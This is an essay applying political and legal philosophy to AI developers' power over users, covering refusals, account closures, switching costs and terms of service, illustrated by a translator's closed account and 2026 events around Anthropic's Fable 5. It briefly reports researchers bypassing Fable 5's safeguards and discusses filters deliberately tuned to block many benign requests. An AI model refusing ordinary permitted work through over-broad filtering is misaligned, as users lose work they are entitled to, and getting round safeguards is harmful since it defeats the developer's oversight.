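Hale's argument begins with a bag of peanuts. The law forbids everyone except the owner to eat them, and the owner can lift that prohibition for five cents. The buyer pays to escape a legal duty that the state will enforce. Hale then turns to a worker with no property. No law forbids him to eat, but the law of property forbids him to eat any food, farm any field, or use any machine that somebody else owns. He needs money to get those prohibitions lifted, and he can get it only by working on some owner's terms. Hale concludes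 that the law of property coerces him into factory work.

The same analysis applies to an AI developer with little adjustment. The law bars the translator from using the company's servers, much as it bans eating the peanuts, and the company lifts that bar if she pays a monthly fee and follows its usage policy. When the company closed her account, it restored the bar, which the state maintains on its behalf. On Hale's account, a company that says it merely declined to deal with her leaves out the state's role in excluding her.

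Hale also argued against limiting coercion to threats to violate a legal or moral duty. If only threats to violate a legal duty count, every legal system forbids private coercion by definition, and nobody could discover that a particular system allows too much of it. If only threats to violate a moral duty count, calling something coercive just repeats the judgement that it is wrong. He therefore proposed using the word without any moral judgement.

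The obvious objection is that if a peanut seller coerces his customers, so does every owner of anything. Hale accepted this, and added that customers and workers coerce in return by withholding their money and labour. On this view, a translator coerces a law firm when she refuses to work on a Sunday for less than double pay. In a footnote to the chapter with his oasis example, Hayek calls a similar use of "coercion" an abuse and names Hale among its sources. He thought that stretching the word so far had almost deprived it of value.

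The reply succeeds against the argument that the company must give hearings because it relies on property, which is coercive. By that argument, the peanut seller would have to give hearings too. Hale did not argue this way, since he insisted that calling an act coercive does not condemn it.

A more limited but still useful point survives. Nobody can defend the company by saying that the state has stayed out of the matter, because the state has chosen to enforce the clause that lets the company close accounts, and it could enforce a different one. Whether it should depends on things Hale's definition leaves out: how much the service matters to the person who loses it, what else she could use, and how much pressure she could apply in return. The translator could apply very little, because the developer would hardly notice the loss of one subscription, whereas a factory has to stop when its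 workers walk out.

### Does a refusal rule anyone?

So far the usage policy has looked more like an instrument of coercion than the refusal has. Another reason to treat them differently is that a usage policy is an instruction people can decide to disobey, just as a driver can break a speed limit and pay the fine. A refusal gives the translator no instruction to follow or disobey, but removes an option, as a locked door does.

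Removing someone's options can itself be coercion, since that is mostly what imprisonment does. The philosopher J. R. Lucas, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counted it as force to prevent someone from doing what he "otherwise could have done by himself alone". By that test, imprisonment is force but the assistant's refusal is not, because the translator can still translate the witness statement herself. She has lost the company's help, which she could never have provided on her own.

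Fuller's distinction between law and managerial direction supports the same conclusion. In the 1969 edition of *The Morality of Law*, he applied his eight principles to a manager directing subordinates. Five suit a manager well enough, since someone who wants orders carried out should announce them, make them clear and consistent, ask for what is possible, and not change them every day. The other three have little force in that setting. Making orders general is only a matter of convenience, retroactive orders hardly arise, and a subordinate has no grievance when the boss tells him to depart from the standing instructions.

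A behaviour specification mostly directs a model, so the model is in the subordinate's position. If that is all the document does, the developer has practical reasons to write it clearly but no duty to the translator to follow it. When the assistant refuses something the specification says it should do, she can complain of a product fault, as she could about a dishwasher that doesn't match its manual, but nobody has broken faith with her as a person subject to rules. The principles of generality, prospectivity and congruence would not apply, although they are the ones she would most want to invoke.

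That conclusion holds only while the specification governs just the product and the company doesn't penalise users for how they respond to a refusal. A person can get past a refusal by rewording a request or by a jailbreak, a technique for tricking a model or its filters into answering anyway. If the company treats such attempts as misconduct and closes accounts over them, the limit on what the model will do becomes a limit on what the user may do, and she can be punished for disobeying it. The translator unknowingly crossed that limit on Tuesday when she split up her text.

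Developers sometimes deliberately set filters to block harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" around the cybersecurity filters on its Claude Fable 5 model, which stop many requests the company believes are probably benign. This is defensible as product design, since a blocked user loses one answer, but it would be indefensible as a rule for punishing people, because many of those it caught would have done nothing wrong. A company that designs its filters this way therefore has good reason not to count a blocked request as evidence against the user.

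### When the state coerces through the company

Fable 5 is also a case in which users lost a service because a government coerced its developer. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of organisations doing defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the United States Secretary of Commerce. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), Lutnick required the company to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply.

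The order did not cover American users. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) told customers that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company later identified the cause as a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's tests showed that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

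The government restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5 (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had worked with the government on a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and had promised officials earlier access to future models whose capabilities matter for national security.

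The government's threat to Anthropic closely fits Nozick's description of coercion, because the company stopped providing the models to avoid the penalties. On Wertheimer's view, it also matters whether the government was entitled to make the threat, which was in doubt. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, yet applied it to foreigners of every nationality. The essay also expresses doubt that letting someone query a model counts as exporting it, since the user never sees the underlying technology.

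The order also fell short of the formal principles. It named one company's products instead of setting a general rule, and the company received it as a confidential letter that took effect immediately. Anthropic protested in terms similar to Fuller's, saying that government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The translator could have made much the same complaint to the company that closed her account.

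Nobody threatened the users. A programmer in Boston who opened her laptop on Saturday morning had lost a tool, and her main complaint was against the Commerce Department, which had coerced the supplier. But Anthropic also made choices that affected her. It cut off Americans too when it could not tell them apart from foreigners, and it accepted that the new filter would flag more harmless requests during routine coding. When that filter stops her from debugging something in July, she gets a notice and an older model answers instead, but she still can't easily tell how much the obstacle reflects Anthropic's own judgement and how much it reflects pressure from officials.

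The government's part in this could at least be challenged in public. The company Legion Legaltech sued the United States on 23 June. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had to answer questions before a committee of the House of Representatives. He said that no other agency had reviewed the order and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026). If Anthropic had withdrawn the models for its own reasons, the programmer could have relied on her contract, but she would have had no comparable right to make anyone explain the decision.

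## Does the freedom to switch to a competitor make such constraints unnecessary?

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, the programmer in Boston could have had another company's model debugging her code within hours, without a hearing or an explanation from the Commerce Department. A developer accused of ruling its users arbitrarily can similarly argue that they are free to leave, whatever power it has over them, and that a company that treats its users badly will lose them.

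### How rivals could do the work of rules

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse: leaving it, which he called exit, and complaining to the people in charge, which he called voice. A customer who starts buying bread elsewhere doesn't have to persuade anyone, and the baker learns from his falling sales that something is wrong. Exit works well enough for bread that customers haven't needed a tribunal to hear their complaints.

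The political theorist Robert Taylor applies the same thought to arbitrary power. He writes within republicanism, a tradition that understands freedom as the absence of domination, which means being subject to someone's arbitrary power. Philip Pettit, its best-known living defender, holds that one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices at will and with impunity. Taylor (2013), in *Market Freedom as Antipower*, argues that perfect competition removes both elements. Supply and demand fix the price, so no seller can set it at will, and a seller who tries loses customers, so he can't do it with impunity. Taylor compares a competitive price to a law because it is general and public, although it changes constantly and nobody enacts it. He concludes that republicans should want competitive markets for the same reason that they want the rule of law.

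If there were dozens of equally good assistants and switching between them took a minute, the translator would have been back at work by ten, and the company that closed her account would have done her little harm.

Competition also allows for variety. In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, Tiebout (1956) asked how local governments could supply the services people want when nobody has a reason to reveal what they would pay for them. He answered that people choose where to live. A family with children picks the town with good schools, and somebody else picks the one with a municipal golf course. The more towns there are, and the more they differ, the closer each resident comes to getting what they want.

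An assistant's rules are a little like a town's services, because everyone gets the same set. A crime novelist and a primary school want different rules about violence, and if there are several developers, each may find one that suits. Customers could choose between procedures in the same way. A cautious user could pay more for a company that hears appeals, while another user could choose a cheaper one that closes accounts on suspicion alone. A law requiring every company to hear appeals would remove the cheaper option.

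Tiebout explicitly assumed that people move freely, know how the towns differ, have many towns to choose from, and live on dividends, so no job ties them down. He also assumed that each town's policies are more or less settled. Two of these assumptions come close to principles on Fuller's list, since people can know how rules differ only if the rules are public, and can rely on the comparison only if the rules are stable. The translator cannot choose an assistant that will translate witness statements if no company discloses what its assistant refuses. Testing four assistants in March doesn't help her much if the companies adjust their filters in April. This kind of sorting therefore works only if developers already observe part of the rule of law.

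Developers might follow rule-of-law values without being required to if enough users preferred companies with clear rules. That seems plausible for refusals, which regular users encounter often, but less plausible for account closures, which are rarer.

### What leaving costs

Suppose the translator's present assistant is worth 100 a month to her after she has paid for it, and the best rival is worth 90. Switching would take time she values at 60, spent once on transferring glossaries and learning how the new assistant responds to instructions. If nothing changes, she gets 1,200 over a year by staying and 1,020 by switching (twelve months at 90, minus the 60).

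Now the company introduces a rule that makes her worse off by some amount each month. She gains by leaving only if that amount is more than 15. Of the 15, 10 is the difference in quality between the two assistants, and 5 is the cost of moving spread over twelve months.

| What happens | Year's value if she stays | Year's value if she leaves | What she does | Her loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new rule costs her 10 a month | 1,080 | 1,020 | Stays | 120 |
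| A new rule costs her 20 a month | 960 | 1,020 | Leaves | 180 |
| The rival adopts the 20-a-month rule too | 960 | 780 | Stays | 240 |
| The company expels her | – | 1,020 | Has no choice | 180 |

Because she can leave, she never loses more than 180 in the year, however bad the company's own rule is. If the rival has the same rule, that limit disappears. Leaving never benefits her, whether she loses 20 a month or 50 under the rule, because she would lose the same amount at the rival and also bear the loss from moving. If the company expels her, she loses 180 immediately, however willing she was to put up with its rules.

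Many republicans would say that the translator's freedom depends on numbers like these. Taylor quotes Frank Lovett, who holds that in a theoretically perfect market people could enter and leave every relationship at no cost, so nobody would dominate anybody. In less perfect markets, domination comes in degrees. Taylor also reports Pettit's view that one person's power to interfere with another varies in intensity as well as in extent. On this view, the 180 roughly measures the company's hold over the translator, which exists even in a year when the company imposes nothing. That hold is modest, but a business that has built its own software around one model might face moving costs many times larger.

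A tool that transferred everything for free would lower her threshold from 15 to 10 and the limit on her loss from 180 to 120. The remainder comes from the rival's quality, which no transfer tool can change. The threshold is higher if she expects to need an assistant for less time. With only three months left, she would switch only if a rule made her lose more than 30 a month.

The figure of 180 is too low for expulsion because it assumes that the translator can retrieve her files before she leaves. The actual translator was locked out with her glossaries still in the account. If rebuilding them raised the cost of moving from 60 to 300, her loss would be 420.

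Suppose also that one user in a thousand loses an account by mistake each year. Avoiding that risk is worth about 0.42 a year to someone choosing an assistant, far less than a difference in quality worth 10 a month, so she could sensibly ignore the appeals procedure. A company with a dreadful procedure would lose few customers over it, and those with the best reason to leave in protest would already have lost their accounts. A well-reported scandal could change that, but the translator's protection would then depend on whether a journalist found her case interesting. Competition pushes companies to improve what most customers notice, such as price, quality and everyday refusals, much more than how they treat the occasional user they throw out.

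### When rivals have the same rules

Hirschman described a market in which competition achieves very little. Several firms sell products with the same fault. Disappointed customers switch from one firm to another, but each firm gains about as many customers as it loses. Sales hold steady, so no manager sees a reason to fix the fault. Customers keep hoping that the next firm will be better, when they might have done more good by staying and complaining.

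AI developers could reach this position without conspiring, because there are few of them, and they face many of the same laws and fear the same bad publicity. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, counts four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the provider. That is far fewer than the large number of towns Tiebout assumed.

A lack of choice among developers is sometimes acceptable. If every developer refuses to help with nerve gas, few people would want a determined user to be able to find one that would help. But if every developer follows the same bad procedure, users can't avoid it by switching. If all four companies closed accounts without giving reasons, the translator could try each in turn and never find one that would tell her what she had done.

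If four companies separately adopt the same rule, it is disputed whether anyone is dominating the people subject to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans tend to treat domination as a relation between agents, and the four companies do not together make up an agent. *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination* takes a wider view, arguing that capitalists dominate workers even when the workers can easily leave any particular firm, and even when a basic income would let them stop working altogether. The dispute matters less for the rule of law, because each company can be criticized separately. A developer that punishes people under an unpublished rule, for example, is still at fault if its competitors do the same.

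The clearest way for rivals to remove the exit option would be to act together. Pettit, quoted by Taylor, says it is easy to see why socialists called nineteenth-century workers wage slaves, given that local employers could jointly blacklist anyone who displeased them. AI companies have good reasons to warn one another about hackers and fraudsters. But if the warnings became a common list of banned users, the translator would lose the full 1,200 that an assistant is worth to her if she were flagged by mistake. Tiebout's model contains a milder version of this problem, because towns also choose their residents. They use zoning laws and informal agreements among estate agents to keep their populations at the size they want, so a person who can't get into her first choice has to take the next best, and the people no town wants fare worst.

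### A ruler one may leave

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson rejects the exit argument at a more basic level. In *Private Government* (2017), a book about employers, she disputes the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz's claim that a firm has no more authority over its workers than a shopper has over her grocer. They reason that an employer can fire a worker just as a shopper can "fire" a grocer by going elsewhere. Anderson replies that on this reasoning Mussolini was not a dictator, since Italians could emigrate. The prospect of losing people may give a ruler a motive to behave better, but he still makes the decisions and doesn't answer to the people he governs.

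Anderson calls a government private when it can give people orders and punish them for disobeying, while treating its reasons as none of their business. She illustrates the limits of being free to leave with coverture, the legal regime under which a woman lost the right to own property or make contracts when she married. If the law had kept coverture but let either spouse divorce at will, a few women would have negotiated something better, but most would have had a free choice among husbands who all started with the same legal authority. Competition between rulers starts from the powers the law gives them, and it may leave those powers largely intact.

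An AI company could use part of this argument in its own defence. Anderson contrasts the worker with the shopper because a butcher remains independent of his customers after selling them meat, whereas a worker sells her obedience along with her labour. The translator is a customer, and the maker of her assistant has no say in how she spends her evenings, while the Ford Motor Company once sent inspectors to its workers' homes to check that they were clean and sober. Anderson also concedes that leaving an employer is generally easier than leaving a country, and leaving an assistant is usually easier still.

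Still, a company gives its customers orders through its usage policy and punishes them by closing their accounts. Within that narrow area, a company that won't explain a closure fits Anderson's definition. She shows that users' freedom to leave doesn't by itself make a company accountable to them. Whether every small, unaccountable power deserves a remedy is a separate question, and the case for one is weak when a user could replace the assistant in an hour.

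Taylor answers this kind of objection with the example of a diner who orders *omakase*, letting the chef decide what she eats. She has submitted to his discretion, but it would be odd to say that he dominates her, because she expects to enjoy the meal and could have eaten somewhere else. Taylor adds that the chef has to stay within limits they both understand, so he may not serve her a burrito. A user who picks an assistant with loosely drawn rules is in some ways like the diner. But the chef's limits apply whether or not the diner could have eaten elsewhere, and the translator's complaint is that the company went beyond any such shared understanding. Switching was also harder for her than for the diner, because the company's system held two years of her work.

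Taylor knows that exit sometimes fails. He discusses the philosopher Nien-hê Hsieh, who argues that workers need a right to contest decisions inside the firm as well as a right to leave it. Taylor accepts this where competition is impossible to arrange, but otherwise prefers that the state make leaving easier, for example through moving grants and better information about other jobs. He shares Lovett's worry that a state powerful enough to police every workplace might itself dominate people. For AI users, the equivalent of a moving grant would be a right to take their files and chat histories with them. The worry about state domination counts somewhat against having officials supervise what assistants may refuse, but much less against requiring a company to tell a user why it closed her account.

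### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI unintentionally tested exit and voice on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, the older model that many of its users used every day. Windows Report's *OpenAI to Bring Back GPT-4o After GPT-5 Backlash* describes people who had built their workflows around GPT-4o and lost it without warning. Others missed its manner. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user whose post crediting the model with helping them through anxiety and depression drew 10,000 upvotes.

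Complaints filled a question-and-answer session that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had arranged on Reddit to discuss the GPT-5 launch. Some users also left. OpenAI reinstated GPT-4o within days, as Ticong (2025) describes in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. Nobody outside the company knows how many subscribers cancelled, so it is hard to tell how much of the pressure came from lost revenue and how much from embarrassment. Altman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued certain things about GPT-4o. He later said that the company had botched the launch, as Roytburg (2025) reports in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*.

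This is good evidence for the company's side of the argument, because a large company reversed its decision over a weekend without a court or regulator having to act. Hirschman would have expected the complaints to work, since managers listen more carefully to people who might leave.

But OpenAI brought the model back only for paying users, although free users had complained too. Leaving was also an imperfect threat, because no competitor could offer GPT-4o, and a user who left in protest gave up any chance of getting it back. That may be why so much of the pressure came through complaints rather than departures.

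VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever removed the model again. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Two weeks was better than no warning, but OpenAI got to decide whether it was plenty, and by then the people who cared were too small a share of its customers for their departure to matter much. A business has to be able to retire old products, so the retirement itself was hardly an abuse. But the favour users had won in August depended on their numbers, and a rule fixing a notice period would have protected them however few they became.

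### The boycott of ChatGPT

Two weeks after the retirement, people began leaving ChatGPT for a different reason. On 27 February 2026 Anthropic lost its contract with the Pentagon after refusing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Within hours OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel ChatGPT. In a statement quoted in Euronews' *Cancel ChatGPT* (2026), it accused OpenAI of agreeing to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", including surveillance and autonomous weapons.

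Users responded quickly. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) cites the analytics firm Sensor Tower, according to which American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in one day on 28 February, against a usual daily change of about 9%. Downloads of Claude rose 51% the same day. That was also the first day more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT, according to Appfigures data cited in The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows*.

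It is much harder to say how many people left for good. A 295% increase brought uninstalls to nearly four times the previous day's number, but the total might still be small. The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* reports the campaign's own count of more than 2.5 million, which combines pledges on a website, shares on social media and data on app use. Some of those people had only promised to leave, and others may have only shared a post. Even if all of them left, they would be fewer than three in a thousand of ChatGPT's more than 900 million users.

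OpenAI kept the contract. Altman first pointed to "technical safeguards" against abuse, then said in early March that the company would add wording to rule out deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. That was a real change, though widespread public criticism probably contributed to it along with the cancellations. Hirschman argued that the customers who leave first are often those who care most, so OpenAI may now hear fewer objections to its military work from its own users.

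The episode suggests that switching is easy, at least for casual users. FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reports advice from technology analysts to download and save old conversations before quitting. In the same week, Anthropic began offering a way to copy into Claude the information another assistant has stored about its user. A person who asks for recipes and holiday ideas could move in a few minutes, but someone in the translator's position would still have to check that her glossaries worked as before. Both the advice and the tool also require that the user can still log in.

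The boycotters also had an alternative, because one leading developer had refused the terms that another accepted. If Anthropic had signed, they would have had the same objection to both companies, plus the trouble of switching (the third row of the table). The government penalised Anthropic for refusing by ending its contract and labelling the company a "supply chain risk". Such pressure gives every developer a reason to adopt the policies officials prefer, and each one that does leaves users with fewer distinct alternatives to switch to.

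It also matters that the boycotters were objecting to a public decision that millions of people had heard about on the same day, whereas developers close accounts one at a time and in private. The translator could post her story online, but she could not cancel her subscription in protest because the developer would already have closed her account.

### A model of one's own

The fullest form of exit is to stop depending on a developer at all. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers set in training that a model needs to run. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model herself, and the developer can't cut off her access or change the model she uses. If OpenAI had published the weights of GPT-4o, users who liked it could have kept it for as long as they wanted.

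Users who switch to a model with published weights lose some quality, but the loss has become fairly small. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, finds that since January 2026 the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. By that estimate, a user whose account a company closes in December can switch to a model with published weights that is roughly as good as the one she was paying for in August.

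The gap may be wider in practice than that figure suggests. Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. This may be because some open models learned the public questions in training. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will spread mainly in repetitive, automated tasks, while closed developers may gain an advantage from training directly on user feedback. First drafts of legal translations are fairly repetitive, so the translator might lose less than most people by switching.

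Few freelancers own machines that can run the largest models, so she would probably rent one from a hosting company. She would then again be subject to terms of service and have an account that somebody else can close. But several hosts can offer the same model, which removes the difference in quality that made up most of her threshold for leaving. If she also kept her glossaries on her own disk, she would lose perhaps an afternoon when a host closed her account without a word.

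## Does accepting the terms of service make a developer's rules legitimate?

A host that closed the translator's account could point to a contract in which she had agreed to let it do so. The developer that first shut her out could do the same. This is perhaps the company's most natural defence, because consent changes what people may do to one another. A boxer can't complain about a punch in the ring that would be a crime in the street. The argument is that if the translator accepted the company's rules when she signed up, she authorised the company to apply them to her and gave up her right to object.

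That claim goes further than saying her contract is valid. Courts usually hold people to documents they signed without reading, because otherwise nobody could rely on a signature. This is a good reason to enforce the document, but it doesn't show that the signer has no grounds to complain about its terms. Her consent can show that only if she has some idea of what she is agreeing to and could refuse without undue hardship. The terms must also be definite enough that they don't cover everything the company might do.

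In *Digital constitutionalism*, the legal scholar Nicolas Suzor (2016) sets a higher standard for social media platforms. The important rules must be clear, well known and unsurprising. The platform must consult its users about changes, and users must be able to leave without losing the work they put in or contact with their friends. An ordinary business such as a gym would fail the consultation requirement, so Suzor's standard suits consent to being governed better than it suits a purchase.

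### Who reads the terms

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies to see how many looked at the licence agreement before buying. Only one or two in every thousand retail shoppers opened it, and most of those read at most a small part. Browsing records would miss buyers who read the licence while installing the program, but they had usually paid by then.

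For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, first circulated in 2016, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 undergraduates sign up to NameDrop, a fictitious social network that presented its privacy policy and terms of service during sign-up. Some 74% skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick way to join. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on it, though it takes about half an hour to read at normal speed. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms of service, which take about a quarter of an hour to read, and 93% accepted them. The terms let NameDrop share data with employers and the National Security Agency, and required users to give up their first-born child as payment. Almost all the students (98%) missed these clauses. Students in an experiment have little at stake, but the software shoppers, who were spending real money, read even less.

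The company can reply that the translator chose not to read the terms. Someone who buys a used car without looking under the bonnet has freely taken a risk, and skipping a long document that you can't negotiate is often sensible. The American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn made the best version of this argument in 1960. He held that a customer who signs a printed form agrees specifically to the few terms she bargained over, and gives blanket assent to the rest as long as they are not unreasonable or indecent.

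On Llewellyn's view, people who click "I agree" assent to a company's practices only if those practices are reasonable. That fairly describes what most people do, but it doesn't help the company much, because the translator disputes whether closing an account without giving reasons is reasonable. Somebody has to settle that on other grounds before her assent can cover the practice.

### Radin and her critics

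The legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin thinks that calling acceptance of such terms "consent" debases the idea of consent. In *Boilerplate*, her 2013 book on standard-form contracts, she also makes the political objection that companies can take away rights people get from legislatures and constitutions, such as trial by jury. A company that prints a waiver in millions of identical contracts removes those rights from everyone who deals with it, without having to win a vote. OpenAI's terms for users outside Europe waive both jury trials and class actions, in which many people with the same complaint sue together.

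The figures from the software sites weaken the reply that a few careful readers can protect everybody else. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued in 1979 that a seller who can't tell careful shoppers from careless ones has to offer them all the same terms, and will make those terms good enough to keep the careful ones. But if a million people shop for a program and at most 2,000 of them open the licence, the seller could lose all 2,000 with little effect on its sales.

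People who read the terms and can publicize their objections can have more influence. After Facebook users protested a proposed change to its terms in 2009, the company promised them a say in future changes. Suzor recounts that it would treat a vote as binding if more than 30% of active users took part. In 2012, 668,872 people voted on a set of changes, and 88% opposed them. Because the voters made up less than 1% of Facebook's users, the company went ahead with the changes, and it also ended binding votes.

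Omri Ben-Shahar, who reviewed Radin's book, granted that customers don't meaningfully agree to the fine print, but argued that this hardly matters because harsh terms can bring them lower prices. Others rely on consumer law to strike out the worst clauses. Both replies may be sound, but neither depends on the customer's consent. The first defends the terms by their results and the second by outside supervision, so a developer that adopts either is no longer arguing that the translator authorised its rules.

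### The sleeping passenger

Consent also requires a real chance to refuse. Locke thought that anyone who merely travels on a country's highways tacitly consents to its government. David Hume replied in his 1748 essay *Of the Original Contract* that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages cannot freely choose to leave. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and would drown if he jumped off, and whose staying aboard therefore doesn't show that he consents to the captain's authority.

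The comparison mostly fails for a product like an AI assistant, because people sign up for it rather than being born into it. The translator subscribed knowingly. She could have chosen another company or kept translating by hand, and by refusing she would have lost only money and time.

If a developer revises its terms two years after a user joined, and her glossaries are already in its system, refusing the new version means moving them. Her consent to the revision is therefore less free than her consent to the original terms, even if the wording has improved.

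Companies sometimes give users a real choice about a single clause and let them keep the service whichever way they choose. A new OpenAI user has 30 days to opt out of arbitration, a private procedure that replaces a court. When Anthropic asked its users whether it could train models on their chats, it kept the existing 30-day limit on storing data for those who declined and extended it to five years for those who agreed. These choices come closer to consent than anything else in the contracts, because the user answers a particular question and can say no.

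Users have limited control over whether developers train on their chats. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined the privacy policies of six American developers as they stood in May 2025. All six appeared to use chats for training by default, and some offered no way to opt out. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also allow the company to train on chats that its systems flag for safety review, even if the user has opted out. Those systems might flag a witness statement about a stabbing, for example.

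### Fifteen platforms and four developers

Suzor read the terms of service of the fifteen highest-traffic English-language social media sites, looking at limits on the company's power, account closure, clarity, changes to the rules, and disputes. Every contract gave the owner broad discretion, and most let it close an account at any time, for any reason or none. Only about half committed the platform to telling users when the terms changed, and several made users responsible for checking. None set up a formal internal procedure for disputes, six required arbitration, and all limited the company's liability, often to about $100.

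A contract shows what a company is allowed to do, which can be much worse than what it does. Suzor accepts this and calls the closure clauses a last line of defence that platforms don't routinely use. The clauses still matter because they keep disputes out of court. A user who argues that a platform misapplied its nudity rule will lose if the platform didn't need a reason to act.

The table compares four AI developers' current consumer terms for users in the United States. Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) cover its services generally, and the company also has further policies for AI. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) cover Grok, the assistant the company launched when it was called xAI. Where a row gives two amounts, the larger applies.

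| | OpenAI, 1 January 2026 | Anthropic, 8 October 2025 | Google, 30 July 2026 | SpaceXSI, 27 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the terms | 30 days' notice of materially harmful changes, others on posting | "At our discretion" | Reasonable notice of material changes, except for new services and urgent cases | A new date at the top of the page |
| Closing an account | Breach, legal duty, or use that could cause risk or harm | Believed breach or legal duty; paid subscriptions also "for any other reason", with a part refund | Material or repeated breach, legal duty, or conduct that causes harm or liability | Any reason, or none where the law allows |
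| Giving reasons first | No general promise | No general promise | Promised, with a chance to respond, subject to exceptions | No general promise |
| Appeal | To the support team | Through the support centre | To Google | By email to support |
| Limit on liability | 12 months' fees or $100 | 6 months' fees or $100 | 12 months' fees or $200 | Amount paid or $100 |
| Disputes | Arbitration, unless the user opts out | Courts in San Francisco | Courts in Santa Clara County | Courts in two Texas counties, or arbitration if that clause fails |

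Google comes closest to the procedural principles. It promises to describe its reason to a user and let her clarify the matter before it acts against her, and to warn her in advance where it reasonably can. It makes an exception where doing so would cause harm or liability to anyone, including Google, or would compromise an investigation or the security of its services. Those exceptions could cover a lot of closures, and Google decides when they apply. Still, a user who got no explanation could ask Google which exception it relied on.

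All four developers offer an appeal, which is more than Suzor found on the social media platforms. Each appeal goes to the company that made the decision, and none of the four contracts sets a deadline for an answer or provides for an outside reviewer.

SpaceXSI reserves the widest power. It may withdraw a user's access for business, financial or legal reasons, "or no reason where permitted by applicable law". Facebook had a very similar clause until May 2009, when it replaced its terms after the protests.

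European users accept the terms in the same way as users elsewhere, but get better terms from the same companies. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* commit it to "acting reasonably and objectively" when it closes an account, and to making reasonable efforts to warn users first so that they can export their data. SpaceXSI needs a "reasonable and valid basis" to close an account in Europe, but may need no basis elsewhere. These differences probably come from European consumer law rather than harder bargaining by users, so legislators had more influence on the terms in this respect than users did by agreeing to them.

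A freelance translator in Lisbon would get only part of the benefit. Consumers there can sue in their local courts, but she uses OpenAI's services commercially, so a separate addendum applies. It requires her to sue in San Francisco and limits her claim to the greater of $100 or a year's fees, as far as the law allows.

### Agreeing to whatever the company decides

Even if the translator had read everything and had a dozen good alternatives, it would still matter what she had agreed to. A reader who joins a library where anyone who returns a book a month late loses her card has accepted that penalty. If the rules instead let the librarian cancel any card at any time, she has accepted that the librarian will decide. When he cancels her card because he dislikes her coat, he can say that she agreed to give him the power, but he can hardly say that she agreed to this use of it.

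In *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes argued that subjects who set up a sovereign authorise everything it later does, so nothing it does can wrong them. This is the purest form of the consent argument, and a developer would need something like it to justify closing accounts for no reason on the ground that users had accepted its terms. Locke rejected the argument for kings, and few people now accept it for governments.

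Much less is at stake in a subscription, and people often sensibly agree to give others discretion. A patient lets a surgeon deal with whatever turns up during an operation, and an elderly man signs a power of attorney so that his daughter can manage his money. But these permissions have a purpose, and the person who holds the power must use it for the benefit of the person who gave it. The daughter may sell his house to pay for his care, but not to buy things for herself. A developer that reserves the right to close accounts makes no such commitment to the user. It may close an account to protect other users, which is legitimate, or to protect itself, and under the broadest clauses it may do so for no purpose.

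So the translator's consent to a broad clause gives the company reasonable latitude to deal with kinds of abuse that nobody had foreseen when she signed up. It gives much weaker support to a closure that serves no purpose she could have recognised, such as one caused by a mistake about a witness statement.

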